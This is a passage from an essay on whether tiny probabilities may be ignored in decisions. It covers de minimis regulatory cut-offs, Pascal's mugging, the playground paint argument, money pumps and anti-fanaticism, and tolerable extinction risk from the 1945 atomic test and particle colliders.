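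The FDA treats particular suspicions in a similar way. It will exempt a chemical if it has no worrying information about it, but not if the chemical's structure gives reason to suspect that it causes cancer, even though a minute trace may still be very unlikely to cause harm. The mugger offers no evidence comparable to a suspicious chemical structure.

### The resolution of evidence

Rethink Priorities defends rounding down by arguing that evidence often can't distinguish one very low probability from another. This defence doesn't apply to small chances that are known. At a well-run casino, you know that a roulette ball has a 1 in 38 chance of landing on 12. At an unfamiliar casino, you might think it equally likely that the wheel is fair and that it always lands on black. Your probability for red would then be half of 18/38, or about 24%, and much of that figure would reflect your ignorance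 about the wheel.

Evidence lets people estimate probabilities only to a limited precision. A weather forecaster, for example, may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. Rethink Priorities argues that people needn't base decisions on differences too small for their evidence to show, so they may treat 0.50001 as 0.5 and, for the same reason, 0.00001 as zero.

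In Monton's version of the mugging, a stranger offers you a billion dollars tomorrow for the dollar in your wallet, and you think the probability that he will pay is one in a billion. But if you refuse, a second stranger might offer you two billion. If the probability of that is above one in two billion, you should keep your dollar. Nobody has evidence precise enough to compare these two possibilities, and a tiny change in either probability would reverse the decision. Monton thinks it is better to ignore both possibilities.

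This defence can answer the common complaint that any threshold for discounting is arbitrary. The threshold depends partly on the quality of the evidence, so it can vary from case to case. The principles of rational choice also stay the same below the threshold, but people can no longer apply them.

Treating a probability as zero because it is too small to measure is harder to justify. A centimetre ruler can't measure the thickness of a sheet of paper, but a million sheets make a thick stack. Rounding 0.50001 to 0.5 barely changes an expected value, whereas rounding 0.00001 to zero removes an outcome completely, however much is at stake. Similarly, when a test finds no trace of a chemical in food, the FDA takes account of the smallest amount the test could have detected instead of entering zero. The plastics industry petitioned for undetectable traces to be exempt, but the FDA did not adopt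 that proposal.

Rethink Priorities accepts that rounding to zero can be reckless, and illustrates this with a case from Richard Chappell and Kosonen. An asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth, and a billion people can each launch a moderately expensive missile that has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If everyone launches, there is a 63% chance that at least one missile succeeds, but nobody will launch if they all round one in a billion down to zero. The chance is known in this case, so the epistemic defence gives no reason to ignore it. If the evidence showed only that the chance was somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million, Rethink Priorities would still recommend acting on one of the higher figures, because wasting a missile is much less serious than losing a chance to save everyone.

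Rounding down is more reasonable when there are comparable dangers on both sides. For example, a terrorist might steal the missile and use it to steer another asteroid towards Earth. If we can't tell from the evidence whether launching is more likely to help or to harm, tiny probabilities provide little guidance, and someone who maximises expected value could agree that they may roughly cancel out. But when one possible error is much more serious than the other, poor evidence is not a sufficient reason to ignore it.

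These arguments moderately support the claim that people *may* sometimes leave tiny probabilities out of their decisions. This permission depends on the circumstances and can end if better evidence arrives or analysis becomes cheaper. Toxicologists are already considering alternatives to fixed thresholds. At a 2025 workshop, they discussed thresholds stated with a range of uncertainty, according to *AI redefine untargeted metabolomics*.

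The permission also doesn't extend to the St. Petersburg game. The coin is fair and the player knows every probability exactly, so the player can't justify ignoring the unlikely prizes by saying that the evidence is too coarse or the calculation too laborious.

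## The playground paint example and whether a cut-off can be a rule of rational choice

A cut-off can be a useful shortcut for a busy official even if it is not a correct account of how to choose, and Adler defended cut-offs only as possible shortcuts. Lundgren and Stefánsson think a cut-off could not belong in a theory of how people should choose. Their simplest argument concerns paint for a playground.

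### Two paints for a playground

A risk analyst has to rank paints for a committee that wants to know only about health risks. Paints A and B are identical except that B contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. In the table, a higher number means a better outcome. The original example has three possible states of the world, but both paints have the same outcome in two of them, so the table combines those two.

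| | No child with the condition uses the playground | A child with the condition uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Paint A | 1 | 1 |
| Paint B | 1 | −1 |

Paint A is at least as good as B in both states and better in one. Decision theorists say that A statewise dominates B, and few of them would deny that you should prefer a dominant option.

Suppose the chance that such a child comes is 1 in 10 million, and the analyst treats any probability below 1 in a million as zero. The analyst then ignores the right-hand column, gives both paints a score of 1, and reports that they are equally good. An analyst without a cut-off would recommend A without needing to know how rare the condition is.

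A reviewer objected that in real life we never know for certain that one option dominates another. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that the paint case is realistic because the analyst's instructions are so narrow. They add that someone who ignores a risk completely has no reason to take even a free precaution against it.

Ignoring a risk is different from accepting one. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects from a medicine that does enough good, and a committee may accept paint B because it is much cheaper. Both consider the risk when deciding, whereas a de minimis principle excludes a risk before deliberation starts.

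One repair is to keep the cut-off but consult the neglected states whenever two options tie. This gives the right answer for the table, but it works only for exact ties. Suppose the committee also considers price, and paint B is one cent cheaper. If the chance of a fatal cancer is 1 in 10 million and a life is worth $6 million, B does 60 cents of expected harm, and the discounter buys it to save a cent. The discounter would make the same choice if B had a 1 in 10 million chance of killing a million children, an expected harm of $600,000. This breaks no dominance principle, because paint A costs more when nothing goes wrong and so no longer dominates, but B is still a much worse choice.

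Regulators' own rules often prevent this error. The British rules, for example, require reasonably practicable precautions even for "broadly acceptable" risks, and choosing the safer of two equally priced paints would surely count as one.

### One risk at a time, or all of them together

The paint argument applies only to rules that ignore a risk completely. Lundgren and Stefánsson have another argument against any rule that gives special treatment to risks below a threshold. They think a sensible threshold must depend on the context, including how many people are exposed, and that this leads to a dilemma.

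Suppose officials may ignore an individual risk of death of up to one in a million if it falls on no more than 10,000 people. A chemical imposes a one-in-a-million risk on everyone in a country of 1,000 towns with 10,000 people each. In each town the chance of a death is about 1%, and the rule allows the council to ignore it. Across the country the expected toll is 10 deaths, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. If the decision is left to the councils, together they ignore a practically certain death, although a de minimis principle is meant to set aside risks that will almost surely make no difference.

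The alternative is to apply the threshold to the whole population over time. A regulator assessing a new chemical would then need to know its long-run effects in combination with every other chemical that later regulators will approve. No real official can work this out, and perhaps even a perfect reasoner couldn't if the future isn't yet settled. Applying the cut-off this way therefore doesn't save the effort that was supposed to justify it.

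As with the driver's journey, the choice of unit matters only to the discounter, who must know the total risk before they can tell whether the local risk counts. A council that maximises expected value can enter 0.01 expected deaths in its own calculation without knowing the total, unless chemicals make each other more dangerous.

In practice, regulators can avoid much of the difficulty by dividing up a tolerable total in advance, as the British aviation authority did when it split an accident rate among a hundred possible failures. They need only a rough guess at the number of risks, not a forecast of the whole future, so the dilemma probably overstates how hard a cut-off is to use. But a limit set this way assumes that small risks matter and add up, while the argument from regulatory practice depends on the opposite assumption.

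### Whether strong knowledge helps

Aven and Seif (2022) defend the practice in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*. They observe that the debate has mostly relied on frameworks that describe risk by probabilities, and also consider frameworks in which uncertainty is part of the risk. Their opponents summarize them as finding the principle a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice".

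The appeal to knowledge starts from the fact that equal probabilities can rest on unequal evidence. Suppose you have excellent evidence that one coin is fair, but all you know about another is that it has either two heads or two tails. Your probability of heads is one half for both, but you can be much more confident in the figure for the first. Similarly, a one-in-a-million estimate might come from decades of accident records or from a guess. A regulator could set a knowledge threshold as well as a probability threshold, and ignore a small risk only when there is strong evidence that it is small.

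This condition seems sensible for officials to adopt, but it would forbid rounding down when the evidence is weak, which is exactly when Rethink Priorities defends doing so. It therefore can't justify ignoring the mugger, whose story has almost no evidence either way.

A knowledge threshold doesn't save the principle from the paint example either. Lundgren and Stefánsson had already specified that the analyst may be certain that paint A carries no risk and paint B a de minimis one. Whatever level of knowledge a regulator demands, one can describe two paints that meet it. The dilemma also remains, because each of the thousand councils could know the chemical's risk precisely. Stefánsson and Lundgren clarify their argument and restate the dilemma in a short rejoinder, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022).

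### Ignoring what would be abnormal

The philosopher Martin Smith (not the Nicholas J. J. Smith who permits discounting in the St. Petersburg game) proposes instead that people may ignore sufficiently *abnormal* possibilities. A possibility is abnormal if, given your evidence, it would need a special explanation. If you drive to the shops and kill somebody, there must be some explanation, such as failed brakes or a pedestrian who ran into the road. If ticket 4,816,203 wins a lottery with ten million tickets, no special explanation is needed, since some ticket had to win.

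The theory has the cumbersome name of normic de minimis expected utility theory. To evaluate an action, you take these steps.

1. Rank the possible states of the world by how much explanation each would need.
2. Remove every state more abnormal than a chosen threshold.
3. Rescale the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to one.
4. Multiply the utility of the action in each remaining state by that state's rescaled probability, and add up the results.

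Probability still determines how much each remaining state counts, but no longer which states to leave out. This solves a problem with probability thresholds. Suppose you want to drill into a wall that has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing blue asbestos and the same chance of containing brown. With a threshold of 1 in 15,000, you may ignore each kind on its own, but not "asbestos", which has a chance of 1 in 10,000. Abnormality doesn't add up as probability does. Finding asbestos at all is exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal kind, so dividing a danger into kinds doesn't let you ignore all of it.

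However, some risks should be added together. Suppose twenty props hold up a damaged roof, which will fall if any one of them fails, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing. The chance of a collapse is about 18%. But if the failure of one prop would be abnormal enough to ignore, so would the collapse, and the theory could permit you to move into the building.

Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three objections that Lundgren and Stefánsson raised to the theory in 2023. One uses the paint example with a condition that is abnormal as well as rare. Smith suggests either accepting that the paints are equivalent for someone who legitimately ignores the difference, or breaking ties by ordinary expected utility. The tie-breaking rule guarantees that nobody chooses a dominated option, but it doesn't apply if paint B is a cent cheaper, because the options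 are then no longer tied.

Another objection is that many abnormal conditions are cheap to treat. Addison's disease and an underactive thyroid can both be fatal without treatment, and it would be foolish to ignore them on the grounds that they depart from normal bodily function. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence, so a patient's symptoms can make a disease a live possibility. Early Lyme disease may have no symptoms, and here Smith imagines somebody with no fever, rash or known tick bite who is booking a holiday. That person may surely ignore the possibility of being too ill to travel. This is convincing about the holiday, but less so about a precaution as easy as spending ten seconds checking for ticks after a walk in the woods.

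The remaining objection is that the worst possibilities are often the most abnormal, so the theory would let people ignore them first. The example is radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release, usually in minute quantities. Smith denies that a low average makes a high reading abnormal. If all you know is that the average is low, a high reading in one sample needs no special explanation, though it would need one if the materials had already passed a thorough test.

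Smith accepts that the theory can sometimes permit people to ignore extreme outcomes, and sees this as an advantage. Imagine choosing between two grocery shops, one of them on a road past some embassies. Driving that way slightly raises the chance that you will hit an envoy's car, wreck urgent negotiations and set off a nuclear war. In an expected-utility calculation, that added risk could outweigh differences in price and distance, which is absurd. The example has some force, but the theory doesn't require you to ignore the war, and also permits you to choose by ordinary expected utility.

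Regulators' cut-offs give this theory little support. If a chemical causes cancer through chance damage to a cell, exposure resembles a lottery. Some exposed person will probably get cancer, and no special explanation is needed when someone does. On Smith's theory, a death from that cancer would then never be abnormal enough to ignore, however small each person's chance. So the theory, which was designed to justify ignoring the mugger, may well imply that it is wrong to use the one-in-a-million cancer limits to ignore deaths.

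### Buttons, swaps and circles

Most discounters set their cut-offs by probability, which raises several formal problems. In 2016 the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs replied to Nicholas Smith that anyone who neglects small probabilities must either violate dominance reasoning or be willing to take arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily little reward. Suppose a button pays a thousandth of a cent and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing you. If your threshold is slightly higher than that, then by that rule you should press it, and press it again each time you survive. Five million presses would pay $50 and carry a 99.3% chance of death. You could avoid this by adding up the risk over the whole series, but then at some point you must refuse a press that is better in every state you are still counting.

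Kosonen shows that discounting also exposes people to money pumps, which are series of trades that seem acceptable one by one but together are certain to leave a person worse off. This happens because discounting violates the Independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom implies, for example, that if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a one-in-ten chance of X to a one-in-ten chance of Y.

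Suppose your threshold for ignoring a probability is 1 in 1,000, and you hold a lottery ticket. The ticket has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching a second round, where it has a 1 in 200 chance of winning $1 million.

- Before the first round, your overall chance of winning is 1 in 2,000, so you treat the ticket as worthless. You gladly pay $1 to swap it for one that pays $100 if it reaches the second round.
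- If your new ticket gets there, the chance of the million is now 1 in 200, which you do count. The old ticket is worth $5,000 to you, so you give up the $100 and pay another $50 to swap back.

You now hold the ticket you began with and have lost $51. If your ticket never reached the second round, you have lost $1 for nothing. A discounter who foresees this could refuse the first swap or resolve never to make the second. Kosonen considers ways to escape exploitation and still concludes that the money pump counts against discounting. The same problem could arise without a swindler. An agency might refuse to pay for a backup valve because it considers two failures in a row too improbable to matter, then pay far more for an emergency one when the first valve breaks.

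Discounters have tried to design better versions. With *tail discounting*, you ignore the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to a total probability of, say, 1 in 10,000 at each end. The result doesn't depend on how finely you divide up the outcomes, so the asbestos problem doesn't arise. But Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise discounting procedure either gives verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to avoid or produces circular preferences.

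Tail discounting can give fanatical verdicts when a wonderful outcome is already fairly likely. Suppose you can either save 1,000 lives for certain or raise the chance of the wonderful outcome from 50% to 50.0001%. That outcome has roughly a 50% chance either way, so cutting off the tails doesn't remove it. If it is good enough, tail discounting requires you to give up the 1,000 lives for a one-in-a-million increase in its chance.

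To avoid this, you might decide that a large enough certain improvement always beats a small enough *change* in probability. That rule leads you in a circle. Imagine a wheel with a million slots that will determine how long you live, with every slot marked a million years. Somebody offers to add one happy year to every slot and take a million years from slot 1. You gain a year for certain, and the loss affects only one slot in a million, so you agree. You then accept the same offer for slot 2, and for each remaining slot in turn. After a million trades, each of which you thought an improvement, every slot is back at a million years. The table shows the same thing with three slots, where each trade adds a year to every slot and takes three years from one.

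| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After the first trade | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| After the second trade | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| After the third trade | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* shows that a few modest assumptions are enough to produce this conflict. Nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism while also holding that preferences shouldn't run in a circle, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that for any outcome there could be a better one and a worse one. The ban on circular preferences is probably the easiest of these to give up, since with a tiny threshold the circle may take trillions of steps, but allowing them is still a serious drawback for a theory of rationality.

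### The costs of counting every probability

People who never discount tiny probabilities can also make self-defeating choices. Because the St. Petersburg game has an infinite expected value, someone who maximises expected money values it above every prize it can pay. You could offer this person a choice between the usual game, played with a blue coin, and a version in which every prize is $1 smaller. If they choose the usual game, you will let them see their prize and then offer to exchange it, for a $2 fee, for a new game played with a green coin. They will accept whatever they have won. Foreseeing this, they realise that choosing the usual game means playing the green one for $2, so they choose the version with smaller prizes. However the blue coin lands, they end up a dollar poorer than if they had chosen the usual game and kept the prize.

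Expected utility theorists often avoid this without a probability threshold by putting a ceiling on utility, so that no prize can be worth more than a certain amount. The mugger can promise more and more happy days, but beyond some point the extra days add hardly any utility, and a small enough chance of getting them all isn't worth the money. The drawback is that improvements must count for less and less as an outcome approaches the ceiling. If the world were already extremely good, saving another thousand lives would add almost no utility.

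Because both fanaticism and its complete rejection have serious problems, Tarsney recommends an intermediate position that allows people to have incomplete preferences, so they needn't rank every long shot against every safe option. The developed version, published in 2026, also permits anyone to maximise a utility with a ceiling, wherever they set it. It rules out unlimited fanaticism, because of cases like the coin games, and it rules out the policy that led round in a circle on the wheel.

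Incomplete preferences can also lead to bad sequences of choices. Suppose you have no settled preference between a long shot at saving millions of people and saving either 100 or 101 people for certain. You might turn down the 101 for the long shot, then exchange the long shot for the 100, and so save one fewer person than you could have. The permissive view deals with this by forbidding you, once you have turned down the 101 for the long shot, to intend to give it up for the 100.

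A critic may object that this view is too permissive. It implies that one person can rationally gamble nearly everything on a remote chance and another can rationally refuse. Even giving up a guaranteed excellent future for a minute chance of a better one need not be irrational. But the view does support a modest version of what defenders of discounting wanted, since it allows you to keep your money when you meet the mugger. It requires neither a cut-off nor a premise about regulators.

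### Whether administrative success supports the principle

An established practice can be evidence for a principle if people have followed it in cases where the principle and its rivals recommend different things. Agencies seldom face such cases in a pure form. Nobody offers them a million trades on a wheel, and a regulator that approved the same deadly button five million times would notice the deaths long before the last approval. When small risks accumulate, agencies often add another rule. They estimate how many people are exposed, set a limit for a whole type of aircraft, or require larger accidents to be rarer. A cut-off can work well as one part of such a system, but a person who adopts it as a basic rule of rational choice has no further rule to correct it.

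Long experience with cut-offs doesn't favour discounting over the alternatives. Someone who maximises expected value, someone whose utility has a ceiling and someone with Tarsney's permissive view could all use a one-in-a-million screening rule when the possible harm is limited and studying each hazard is expensive. So even if every theory in this area has defects, as a defender could answer, that experience doesn't break the tie in favour of discounting.

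The playground committee could reasonably adopt such a rule itself and not commission a cancer study for any paint whose estimated risk is below one in a million. The rule would save money and probably harm nobody. But if the analyst then reports that paint A is safer than paint B at the same price, the reason for the rule no longer applies, because the committee already has the information and can use it for free.

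## Particle colliders, the first atomic test and tolerable extinction risk

A screening rule is easiest to defend when the possible harm has a limit. Scientists and officials have occasionally had to decide whether to run an experiment that, according to some theory, might kill everyone. If they had used a cut-off for extinction risk, that would support the argument from regulatory practice much more directly than a cut-off for packaging does.

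### The atmosphere in 1945

By 1942 the physicists planning the American atomic bomb had noticed that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to start others, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Several of them did the calculations and found this "incredibly impossible", according to an interview with the physicist Hans Bethe described in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The first test went ahead in July 1945.

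In a technical report dated August 1946, a year after the test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued that burning air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They gave no probability, but admitted that some more complicated kind of burning might keep itself going. They called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

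In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project. She reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

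This figure is of doubtful value. Accounts of it differ. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives three in a million, but Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million, a ninth as large. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

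Kent nevertheless suspects that Compton did say it, because Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article and would have had good reason to if it were wrong. If so, the figure is the risk one physicist thought tolerable in wartime, not an estimate of the actual risk. But Buck also quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with any limit above zero.

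### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, recounts that readers wrote to *Scientific American*, worried that the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it couldn't, but mentioned another speculative danger. The laboratory's director then asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the possible disasters, and Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* considers three of them.

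- A collision might create a black hole that swallows the Earth. The reviewers calculated that gravity in the collisions would be far too weak.
- Empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip it into a lower one. The change would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- A collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks. If it were stable and negatively charged, it could attract ordinary nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

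The reviewers relied on theory to dismiss black holes. They thought theory alone was also enough to rule out a dangerous strangelet, which requires four conditions, all of which experts consider unlikely. They found theory less conclusive about the vacuum, so they turned to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. If so many natural collisions have done no harm, the chance of harm from one more must be very small. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would trigger a change in the vacuum.

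Strangelets are harder to rule out this way. Cosmic rays hit iron on the Moon without destroying the Moon, but debris from these impacts moves so fast that further collisions would probably break up a strangelet. RHIC's beams meet head-on and might leave one almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed this gap and looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If these collisions produced dangerous strangelets, some would end up inside new stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. Other critics then objected that a strangelet might survive long enough to start growing at RHIC but decay long before a star could sweep it up, and the Brookhaven reviewers acknowledged this gap.

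The table gives the two groups' upper limits for a ten-year run. The last column multiplies each limit by the six billion people alive at the time.

| Evidence | Upper limit on the chance of disaster | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Moon: iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon: very heavy nuclei hitting iron, at the older energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
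| Moon: very heavy nuclei hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 (no limit) | 6 billion |
| Stars: rapid destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Stars: destruction over up to a billion years | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

These are upper limits, not estimates, and all are compatible with zero risk. The Brookhaven group took the first row very seriously because it thought that strangelets were more likely at lower energies and that iron was a good enough substitute for gold.

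### Who decided how much risk was acceptable

Nobody set an acceptable probability in advance. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven physicists said that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a number. The group then refined its calculation, which lowered the limit to 1 in 100,000. It also deleted the word "comfortable" and said that it would not try to decide what limit was acceptable.

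Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Their upper limit on the risk was 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If the true risk were that high, the chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years would be about 63%.

According to Johnson, no outside body judged whether the risk was acceptable. The Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven, regulates its own laboratories. Walter Wagner, a critic of the collider, sued twice to stop it, but neither suit led a court to examine the question. Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote a book about catastrophes, observed that every member of the review panel either planned to take part in the experiments or wanted their results. He argued that the research was not worth even a slight risk of global catastrophe, because its purpose was to satisfy scientific curiosity.

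CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, published its main safety review of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. Four of the five authors worked in CERN's own theory division. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculate that cosmic rays have already caused collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and about 10³¹ across the visible universe.

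Some theories with extra dimensions allow the LHC to make microscopic black holes. To assess this risk, the review relies on an argument from Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Such black holes should evaporate almost instantly. If they didn't, most would carry an electric charge, and charged ones produced by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun without doing any harm. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to be dangerous, or those produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

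Ellis and colleagues conclude that there is "no basis for any conceivable threat", but their conclusions include neither a probability of disaster nor an acceptable limit. Mangano did mention probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The question arises again with each more powerful machine, and Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) have already studied it for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*.

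These decisions give very little support to the argument from regulatory practice. The reviewers mostly claimed that a disaster could not happen, not that it was too improbable to matter. The nearest thing to probability discounting was De Rújula's remark, quoted in *New Scientist*, that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. The first Brookhaven draft also treated a small limit as reassuring in itself, but its authors withdrew that claim when challenged.

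### Kent's tolerable extinction risk

Kent asks what limit would be consistent with the way governments treat ordinary hazards.

1. Start with the expected number of deaths among the six billion people then alive.
2. Assume that society is not risk-seeking, and that *N* deaths are at least *N* times as bad as one. A 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is then at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. Kent doubts that anyone would have authorised RHIC if it had been sure to kill 120 people.
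3. Find an accepted limit. Britain's radiation protection board told operators of nuclear waste sites to go on reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it was below 10⁻⁶ a year. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent takes five as a representative number.
4. Scale the limit. Six billion deaths are about a billion times as many as five, so the tolerable probability is about a billion times smaller, or 10⁻¹⁵ a year.
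5. Add future generations, if they count. Ten billion people living for 100 years each, over the billion years that the Earth has left, come to 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times more than are at stake today, and the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

Kent says that the risk should be much less than these figures, and presents the last step as controversial.

A discounter can reject step 2, since it assumes that a tiny chance of an enormous loss keeps its full weight. Step 3 is also questionable, because the board's absolute limit was 10⁻⁵, and 10⁻⁶ was only the level at which operators could stop looking for improvements. Using the higher number would give 10⁻¹⁴, as would starting from the British nuclear regulator's limit of 10⁻⁴ a year for the death of one member of the public, a figure that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) mentions as an example. But even a change of several powers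 of ten would leave Kent's limit far below most of the limits that the collider reviews established for strangelets.

Another way to set a tolerable extinction risk is to extend the societal risk criteria for industrial accidents to N = eight billion deaths. The British line (0.01/N) then gives about 10⁻¹² a year and the Dutch criterion (10⁻³/N²) about 10⁻²³. No regulator extends them anywhere near that far. The British line starts from a single judgement about accidents that kill 50 people, and eight billion is 160 million times as many.

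The table compares these figures with the "asteroid test", a proposal that some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed. Under this test, an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which Kent puts at about 10⁻⁹ a year.

| Basis | Highest tolerable yearly risk of extinction | Expected deaths a year among eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ | 8 |
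| British line, extended | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| Kent, people alive now | 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Kent, with future generations | 10⁻²² | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Dutch criterion, extended | 10⁻²³ | 10⁻¹³ |

Kent's limit for people alive now and the British line both fall in proportion as the number of deaths rises, but Kent's is more than a thousand times lower because it starts from a much stricter rule. An accident that kills five people with a probability of 10⁻⁶ a year has an expected toll of 0.000005 deaths a year, while the British figure for 50 deaths allows 0.01 deaths a year.

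So existing rules don't determine a tolerable extinction risk to within even a factor of a billion. But each of the extended limits is much lower than the limit for a small accident. The last two are millions of times lower than Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion. Someone who followed Monton would treat a 10⁻²⁰ chance of extinction as zero, though both limits would forbid it.

Kent objects to the asteroid test on the grounds that one danger doesn't justify adding another. Everyone alive will die within about 120 years, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year.

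### When the safety argument may be wrong

Probabilities like 10⁻⁴⁰ raise a further problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report can tell us only how probable a disaster is *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. You think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the overall risk about a thousand times the reported figure. The overall risk would still be about one in a million if the reported figure were 10⁻⁴⁰.

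A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The argument by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far greater than the risk they were trying to exclude.

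Such errors have happened. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. NASA's Cassini probe, which carried plutonium, swung past the Earth in 1999. Johnson reports that NASA put the chance of a software error making it burn up during the flyby at 3 in a trillion. Cassini passed safely, but a few weeks later NASA lost another spacecraft at Mars because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones.

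The collider arguments have also needed correcting. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) noted that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody is left to observe the planets that didn't survive. To avoid this bias they used the ages of planets, and they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that their reasoning contains a fundamental error and that, on conservative assumptions, one of its steps is too optimistic by a factor of 100. For twelve years, Kent's own article overstated one of Brookhaven's limits by a factor of two, and Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) repeated the mistake.

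A discounter who relies on the published number and has a threshold of one in a million would dismiss the report's one-in-a-billion risk. Once they allow for a possible flaw in the report, the risk is just above their threshold and they have to count it, as an expected loss of about 8,000 lives. Risks would rarely fall below even Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion. For the second term to do so, the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw would each have to be below about 1 in 45 million, if they were equal, and few scientific arguments deserve that much confidence. Discounters therefore can't apply their rule just by looking up a number, though this doesn't refute discounting, because someone with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would still ignore the risk.

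The weakest point in the calculation is the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. The risk would then be tolerable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 0.15%, and they think it would be bold to assume this without further argument. But a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and Jaffe and colleagues note that finding a flaw in their own cosmic-ray limits would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. Independent arguments help for the same reason, since the evidence from dense stars would still hold if black holes turned out not to evaporate.

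### Whether strict limits would stop research

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, raises the objection that if tiny probabilities matter, claiming a big enough disaster could "prohibit almost anything". Ord and colleagues consider a version in which nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for this to happen, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two possibilities cancel out. This answer works for pencils but not for colliders, because somebody has described a mechanism, however speculative, that requires the collider to be switched on.

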